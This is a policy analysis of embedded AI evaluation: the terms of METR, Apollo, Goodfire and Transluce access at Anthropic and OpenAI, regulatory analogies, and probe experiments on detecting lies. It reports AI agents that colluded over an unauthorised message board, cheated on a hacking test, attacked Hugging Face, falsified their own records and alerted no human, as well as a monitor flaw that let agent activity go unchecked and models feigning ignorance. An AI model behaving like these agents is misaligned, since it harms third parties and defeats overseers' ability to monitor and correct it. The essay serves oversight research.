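EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment and workspace. The fullest account of the terms outside Anthropic's own announcement is Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Сизов reports that the METR team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

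This arrangement defines METR's access by comparison with that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff instead of listing files. This keeps the scope flexible, because when those staff get a new tool, METR should get it too. "Employee-like" access could mean almost anything without a specified job, since an AI company's accountants and training engineers see very different things, and presumably few people in either group can copy the weights. Choosing the risk assessment staff removes much of that ambiguity, but it also means that anything Anthropic keeps from them will probably stay hidden from METR.

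METR's broad purpose is to assess the risks from Anthropic's models, incidents involving them and the company's safety practices, and then publish its conclusions. Anthropic has given up any right to veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

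This arrangement mainly limits what METR may publish and puts comparatively few limits on what it may see. Fixing the categories in advance matters because it prevents Anthropic from adding a new category of confidential information when it reads an embarrassing draft. METR has shown some willingness to publish awkward findings. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development worried people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

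Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both arrangements give the outsiders desks and daily contact with staff. But bank examiners have legal powers, and American law generally keeps their findings confidential, whereas METR has no legal powers and will tell the public what it finds. Anthropic says it prefers to publish through an intermediary because releasing some evidence directly would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders instead examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about the risk.

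Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face, among others. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but it concedes in its announcement with Accenture that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it will have a harder time than METR persuading sceptics that it is independent.

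### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI wrote a separate set of terms for each of its four assessors. Depending on the project, the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out common protocols, including ones for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

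METR has the most freedom. OpenAI has asked it to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and see what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed resources, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second assessment, in which METR would examine the monitoring itself.

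A warrant for a house is similar, since it fixes the address but lets officers decide where inside to search first. OpenAI's choice of its largest run was also sensible, because size has nothing to do with how well the model behaved. This makes it harder to accuse the company of picking a run it knew to be clean. But METR's access is limited to that run, so it would apparently need OpenAI's permission to trace a strange behaviour back to an earlier model or a smaller experiment.

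Apollo's agreement starts from claims instead of a training run. Its six staff have four months to assess four statements about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on it:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

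Apollo will do this in two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, and monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. It also promised researchers to explain it all. Apollo's access depends largely on what is selected and what counts as relevant, but OpenAI's announced terms don't specify who decides either.

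Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence that its conclusions rest on, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it considers this freedom an essential part of the deal.

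Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and casual remarks are weak evidence, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may well deter employees who have doubts about a safety test from approaching them.

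Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, has the assignment most directly concerned with model internals. Its researchers will use their own platform to analyse those internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right. The work may be very useful, but the arrangement is closer to a developer hiring a specialist than to outside oversight.

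Under the published terms of its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee is the closest equivalent to a neutral magistrate in those terms, though the foundation it belongs to controls OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing, must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

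The table compares the main arrangements. It leaves out Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI, and Transluce, whose terms appear in an earlier table.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | What the inspector may see | Purpose | How long | Use of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, in a reasoned request | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Compliance, or systemic risk | No end date required | Confidential; deletion after use; may lead to binding measures |
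| EU code of practice | Mostly the developer | Released versions, a version with few safeguards, chains of thought | Systemic risk | About 20 business days for most evaluations | Evaluators may publish, normally after a delay of at most 30 business days |
| U.S. voluntary framework | Not public | Advanced models; depth not public | Not public | Up to 30 days before release | Not public |
| California SB 53 | The statute | The developer's reports and summaries | Catastrophic risk | Continuing | Developers publish some reports; the state keeps others confidential |
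| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not enacted) | The Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights, architecture | Likelihood of serious incidents | Seven years, unless renewed | Advice to Congress on permanent oversight |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, using its own risk staff as the benchmark | Internal tools; conversations with staff | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | METR publishes; redactions only in preset categories |
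| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI chooses the run, METR the priorities within it | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | Misaligned behaviour | Set by one training run | METR may publish, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI, within four agreed claims | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant data, approved staff | Whether models subvert controls | Four months | Two public reports, after redactions |

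Nobody on this list has both a legal right to inspect and a promise of employee-like access. The Commission can require access but has to explain each request. METR has fairly free access at Anthropic, but only with Anthropic's permission.

### Has OpenAI kept its word?

OpenAI's programme plainly falls short of what Altman promised, as its critics argue and as Transluce acknowledges of its own pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, since no law required OpenAI to do this, but he also concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He hopes the pilot will lead to something larger.

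After OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees, Tomek Korbak told followers on X that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak was not a neutral witness, having just been dismissed, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew from experience how outside investigators had worked there.

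OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Its broader defence is that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. That is true, and Anthropic said the same when it announced its partnership with Accenture, but Anthropic still chose to give METR more access. The lack of standards is a better explanation for why the programmes differ than for why OpenAI's is the narrower one.

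Apollo's dispute with OpenAI became public in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale now think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. Faisal reported that OpenAI calls Apollo's description of the narrowed scope a mischaracterisation.

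Apollo does not object to scope as such. In its own principles, it proposes organising evaluations around a developer's safety claims, with evaluators trying to verify or disprove each one, which is a fairly disciplined way to state a purpose in advance. Scope becomes a problem when the material evaluators can see is narrower than the claim they are testing. If Apollo is right that OpenAI has confined it to one part of one model's training, that access might be enough to say something about the incentives in that part. Apollo could not use it to show that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that is in the records of internal use.

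## Why do evaluators ask for standing access?

Evaluators of frontier models say they often don't know where to look for a problem or what it would look like. A housing inspector may not know whether a building's wiring is faulty, but does know which building to visit and what faulty wiring looks like. Whoever writes the scope of an AI inspection has to guess where the trouble will be, and evaluators doubt that anyone can guess well.

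### Trouble that starts before release

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model in its final form, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research gives three reasons why this is too late. First, a model may do serious damage while only its developer is using it, for instance by running without authorisation inside the company or sabotaging its successor. Second, the risk also depends on the developer's arrangements, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) had already warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in front of evaluators and differently afterwards.

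The attack on Hugging Face fits the first of these worries, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded from it that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing.

All this supports early access more than permanent access. A regulator could authorise one inspection halfway through training and another before the developer uses the model internally. Evaluators reply that a developer's systems change too quickly for occasional visits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that developers keep retraining their internal models, assigning them new work and giving them new tools and permissions. An inspection of a company's monitoring in March may reveal little about its monitoring in June.

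The claims that evaluators want to check can also cover long periods. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims about subversion that Apollo later used in its pilot at OpenAI, and argues that checking them requires persistent, deep access. One is that models never attempted subversion while in use inside the company, which an evaluator cannot establish from a single visit. But the evaluator does not necessarily have to be there the whole time, because the developer could keep full logs and let an inspector read them later under a limited authorisation. That depends on the logs being complete and accurate, and OpenAI's logs were neither fully complete nor fully accurate.

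### Not knowing what to ask for

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe one of the flaws it uncovered, in which changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

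An outsider applying for access could have named the monitoring system, but not that setting. The pilot also had a defined target and an end date, so it supports the case for deep access and freedom to choose methods at least as well as the case for standing access.

Standing arrangements have a clearer advantage after an accident. Evaluators who already work at a company know its systems and have signed the necessary agreements, so they can start at once. No such arrangement existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack ended.

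Apollo Research makes a different argument, based on expertise. A developer's staff know far more about their own training runs than any outsider could learn, but detecting scheming takes other skills, which an outside organisation can develop by studying several developers. Apollo says that this benefit depends on such assessments becoming normal, and that a single project with one cooperative company wouldn't be enough.

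### How much the advocates ask for

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident. They would accept periodic reviews of flexible length only as a stopgap for developers that can't manage this yet.

However, they suggest that developers limit evaluators' permissions to those of the relevant internal staff, keep evaluators physically away from unrelated work, log what they do and compare it with the approved scope of the review. As a precedent, they cite the European Central Bank's on-site inspections, which have a scope, timetable and resources fixed in advance. An assessment under these limits could continue indefinitely and still cover only part of the company.

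The best-known statement of what evaluators want is an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep editorial control.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
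3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may seek redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding is safe if the findings are unflattering.
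5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's "highly privileged employees", except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The last condition applies only "for the purposes of their evaluations", so even this letter ties access to a purpose, and it doesn't call for permanent access. Several signatories lead or work for organisations that would carry out the evaluations, so they have a professional interest in the outcome. But an evaluator with no experience of these companies would have been a worse judge of what the work requires.

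These proposals are therefore closer to a scoped authorisation than the slogan "employee-like access" suggests. They differ from it mainly over who decides that a record is relevant, and whether the evaluator has to explain its relevance before seeing it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best available test of a narrow scope. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results and describes the terms in unusual detail.

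The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13.

The table compares these terms with what Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend on the seven design questions in their paper, published a few weeks later.

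| Design question | Recommended | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment | Agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in one incident |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as comparable employees | From datasets that OpenAI supplied and conversations with nine researchers |
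| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six days |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after incidents | After an incident |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand | Seven questions and a range of dates, agreed after the attack |
| What may evaluators publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact | One detailed report, with a broad right to redact |
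| Where do serious concerns go? | To a senior safety employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | No published procedure |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board and worked together to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged the agents to look for ways to cheat.

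About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model. The investigators could not query that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This ruled out the obvious experiment of putting the model in a similar situation and varying the conditions.

### What the first transcripts missed

On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with the full contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had assembled these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses.

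That search missed most of the relevant activity, although it sounds sensible. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of the fifteen messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

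For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the main message board during the incident. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that these transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

The additional transcripts changed what the investigators understood. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which happened in about 7% of the transcripts. They also discovered that a word they had taken for the phase of a project was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the cheating. Even an honest, careful report based on the first 285 transcripts could have missed both findings.

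Keywords chosen in advance left out about 70% of what mattered, which should worry anyone drafting a scoped authorisation. A second keyword search largely fixed the problem because it was based on how the agents communicated, which the investigators understood by then, and because they could measure what it missed. Evaluators who couldn't revise the search after the first visit would have had to publish with the gap.

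### What stayed outside

OpenAI widened the set of transcripts, but the questions and dates stayed the same. According to Redwood's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), this meant the investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

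They also could not investigate two things that OpenAI disclosed in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal software store that later hosted the message board, and July 13 as the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but the investigators had no authority to check the reason for the start date.

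Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought with good reason that the excluded part probably mattered more than the part his colleague investigated. An attack on another company is serious, but a developer that loses control of its own systems may also lose the means of noticing and stopping the next attack. If agents had been setting up message boards for two months, the important question is why nobody had stopped them, and it was not among the seven that were investigated. In OpenAI's defence, an investigation originally planned for two days could not have covered everything, and the one it allowed produced far more public detail than companies usually release after a security failure.

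The end date also made the evidence from the permitted period less reliable. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had obtained administrator permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought tampering was unlikely, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from those last days. A date limit can therefore leave an inspector unable to tell whether the permitted records are intact.

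### Was the scope too narrow, or did the wrong party set it?

In this case, the company under investigation chose the dates and had to agree to every question. No neutral judge approved the scope, as a warrant would have required. The case therefore doesn't prove that scoped investigations fail, though advocates of standing access could cite it as proof.

The questions show some effect of this. Shortly before the agreement, METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover. Six of the seven questions closely match items on that list, but three other items were deferred: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, about whether the test itself had contributed. The question was reasonable and the answer was informative,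 but it was also the question most likely to produce an excuse.

A neutral person might have insisted on METR's three missing topics. But that may not have been enough, because in late July they might not have known about the message boards in May or the compromise after July 13. Either OpenAI would have had to disclose both, or the investigators would have needed a way to seek wider permission once they found out. Police can apply for a second warrant if they discover that a suspect has a second house, but METR and Redwood could only ask OpenAI.

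OpenAI twice agreed to provide more data, which suggests that a narrow authorisation can be widened, but the decision was always OpenAI's. On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set of data that would give them more assurance, and said they could also proceed without it if the report explained the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling the data would take substantial time. It offered the larger set only after the investigators' draft had shown how much was missing, and a less cooperative company could have declined to offer it even then.

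OpenAI also had broad control over publication. It agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, but the investigators were free to make it.

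Evaluators with standing access who had been at OpenAI since May might have heard about the message boards from staff. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create such boards since at least that month, though the report doesn't establish when the researchers noticed. But OpenAI's employees already had standing access, and the attack still happened. Standing access helps only if the person who has it looks in the right place and can get the company to act.

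The case is therefore strong evidence against letting the inspected company set the scope, and fairly strong evidence against deciding what material to cover before anyone understands the incident. It is weaker evidence for standing access, because a neutral person who could extend the dates and add questions at short notice might have dealt with most of the problems.

### Access is not evidence

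Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a point in its title that both sides tend to neglect. Companies have promised to give evaluators access, but the promise's value depends on whether the results are useful.

METR and Redwood had far more material than three people could read in six days, with many of the transcripts running to millions of tokens. They handed most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which the investigators had no time to read. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

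The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges that the model could have lied in its analysis, and that reading about agents colluding might have made it more inclined to collude. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught them. An outside tester is in a weak position if the only practical way to read a company's records is to ask one of the company's models what they contain.

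Standing access would give evaluators more records every day but no more people to read them. Axios reported that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing were already putting pressure on evaluators in July. Apollo Research, which strongly supports embedded evaluation, warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

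A definite scope can help evaluators estimate what their search missed. The investigators were studying one message board over one week, so they could draw 100 messages at random and check how many came from agents in their transcripts. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. An evaluator told to look for anything dangerous would have no obvious list to sample from, and would find it much harder to make such an estimate.

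### Inspectors who stay

Nuclear power has the closest legal equivalent to employee-like access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American reactors, stations inspectors at the plants. Its regulations require the operator to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to ordinary security and safety checks. The operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. But the commission also has a written inspection programme, so its inspectors have both a standing right to enter and a planned set of things to check.

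Federal law gives national bank examiners similarly broad powers. They may thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs, and some are stationed permanently at the largest banks.

The usual objection to such arrangements is capture, where inspectors come to share the outlook or serve the interests of the company they inspect. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report found a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One manager told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

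Being on site isn't always the cause, though. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining holding back the pressure. Federal auditors later found that the commission's inspectors had seen warning signs, such as acid deposits and clogged air filters, without recognising what they meant, which was a failure of expertise. The commission's managers showed clearer signs of deference when they let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced that decision.

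*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) points the same way. It compared federal and state examiners, who take turns examining the same banks under a set rule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. The paper attributed the difference partly to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy, and found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks later. An inspector's employer may matter at least as much as where the inspector is based.

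Regulators have tried to limit capture with rules on staff rotation and later employment. The nuclear commission has traditionally moved its resident inspectors to another plant after some years. Certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised for a year after leaving their agency. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, mainly to stop them from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn the company's systems, and familiarity with those systems is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

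AI evaluators already face pressure because they depend on companies to invite them in. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's independence as AI companies expanded their work with evaluators. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR admits that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions.

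METR's investigators felt pressure because they needed companies to keep inviting them. Long familiarity and money don't explain it, since they had spent only six days at OpenAI and had taken no fee. A legal right to inspect would free AI evaluators from this worry because, like nuclear inspectors, they wouldn't need an invitation. A permanent but voluntary arrangement could make the worry worse, because an evaluator with a desk, a team and years of work at one company has more to lose by offending it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants secure funding and protection from retaliation for this reason, but neither would oblige a company to invite the same evaluator back.

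## How much access does each purpose need?

Whoever drafts a scoped authorisation has to estimate what access a question needs before anyone has tried to answer it. Experiments on AI audits suggest this is realistic for some questions. An auditor measuring whether a model favours one group of people over another needs many answers from the model but almost no view of its internals. An auditor looking for lies gains a lot from seeing one layer of activations, as long as the auditor has prepared for that kind of lie. The experiments are much less useful for estimating what access an auditor needs when the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is.

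### Why outputs may not be enough

The argument that auditors need more than a model's outputs goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who can only ask questions may find an input that triggers a failure but can't show that no such input exists. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

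Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Matching answers wouldn't rule out pandering, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a classifier to tell which kind of user the model is answering. If the classifier can't do it, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, because a model can't adjust its answers to something its activations don't represent. But a classifier can also fail because it is badly designed, and if it succeeds, the model may still represent a user's politics without pandering to them.

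The paper also matches auditing techniques to the access they require. Hand-written attacks need only queries, and some automated attacks need word probabilities. Studying activations, retraining the model and using gradients to search for damaging inputs all need white-box access or something close to it. Checking the training data for bias requires "outside-the-box" access, the paper's term for access to the developer's documents and data.

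Every technique on the list that needs white-box access would also work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, because such an interface only prevents users from copying the weights. Building interfaces flexible and secure enough for this was still an open research problem in 2024, but if they work, an authorisation for any purpose could forbid copying.

A list like this tells a drafter which techniques a permission allows. It doesn't show how much better the audit would be.

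### Measuring what access adds

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure that. Their lie-detection experiment was one of three, all with the same design:

1. Choose an audit question whose right answer the researchers already know, and a score for how close the auditor comes to it.
2. Build a probe to do the auditor's job. Here the word covers any small neural network that answers the audit question, even one that sees only outputs.
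3. Vary three resources: how far into the model the probe can see, how many queries it has to learn from, and how large it is. Size stands in for computing power.
4. Train and test probes at every combination of the three, with 64 runs for each.
5. Draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map.

The auditor receives information *S* and wants to know a fact *ψ*, which the probe estimates as *h*(*S*). If the same contour line passes through a point with much access and little data and a point with little access and much data, the auditor can trade one resource for the other and do equally well. If adding access never moves the auditor to a better contour, the extra access does not help determine *ψ*.

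| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the difference in average prediction between one group and another? | Does the answer the developer handed over really belong to this query? | Did the model lie here? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three layers | Prediction, raw score, then three layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then six layers |
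| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Score | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

In all three experiments the probe saw the layer nearest the output first and then worked inward.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the fairness gap is 0.15, and an auditor who estimates 0.12 has an error of 0.03.

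AUROC measures how well a probe separates two groups, such as lies and honest replies. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. For example, if one reply in a thousand is a lie, a probe that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies raises more than 50 false alarms for every lie it catches.

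### Fairness gaps and falsified answers

Seeing the internals reduced the error in estimating the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite an accurate estimate.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a fact about outputs:

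Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The auditor's main difficulty is estimating two averages, and more answers improve those estimates. An authorisation for this purpose could leave out the internals with little loss, but it should guarantee enough queries. Offering activations while capping the auditor at ten queries would favour the less useful kind of access. However, explaining a gap is a different purpose from measuring it. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased.

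The experiment on falsified answers gave nearly the opposite result. In it, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different one. The researchers chose the substitute query to produce the opposite prediction with about the same confidence while resembling the original as closely as possible.

Probes with access to only the prediction stayed at chance, about 0.50, regardless of data or computing power, because a yes or no alone contains no information about the query that produced it. Adding access to the raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total is about 0.69, which is well above chance but not enough for a reliable detector. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the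 prediction.

The researchers also tried a cruder way of cheating, in which they substituted the closest query with the opposite prediction and didn't match the confidence. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and access to the raw score alone was enough to catch almost all of them. So the access an auditor needs depends partly on how skilfully the developer cheats, which nobody drafting the authorisation can know. A drafter who expected the crude method could reasonably authorise access only to raw scores, and the auditor would then miss much of the careful cheating.

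Both experiments used tiny networks with five inputs and a yes-or-no output. They are good evidence about the logic of the two questions, since averages are facts about outputs and a prediction alone doesn't show its source. The exact numbers probably won't carry over to frontier models.

### Lies

The third experiment used real language models, though they were well behind today's frontier. Each model had to say whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. Some instructions told it to answer truthfully and others to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

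Access to the first layer, 97% of the way through the network, raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and using a probe about 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for auditors who couldn't see any layers, but only about 0.06 for those who could.

More data almost made up for the missing access. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. But scores differed widely between models, as the results for the largest probes show.

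| Model | No layers, 3,000 transcripts | One layer, 100 transcripts | One layer, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For Mistral, an auditor would do better with the extra transcripts than with the layer. For Gemma the choice makes no difference, and for Qwen the layer is far more valuable. The probe's results on Mistral also kept improving as it used deeper layers. A regulator who set an access rule after studying Qwen would therefore set the wrong one for Mistral, and could not know this without first getting the access needed to compare the two models.

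The comparison may also understate how much extra data can help. The 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements for each model, so the later ones added little variety. An auditor with 3,000 different statements might close more of the gap.

Still, these results are encouraging for scoped authorisations. If the purpose is to detect a familiar kind of lie, an auditor allowed to read one late layer gets nearly all the benefit of reading six. A drafter can specify that layer by its depth, which is much easier than describing in advance what its activations contain.

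### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The same probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

In one of the new kinds, a user announces a harmful purpose, such as attacking the government's computers, and asks whether the model knows the answer to a technical question. The model says no, although it had shown under neutral conditions that it knew. In another version, the model picks a wrong answer from a list. A safety inspector who believed these replies would underestimate what the model can do.

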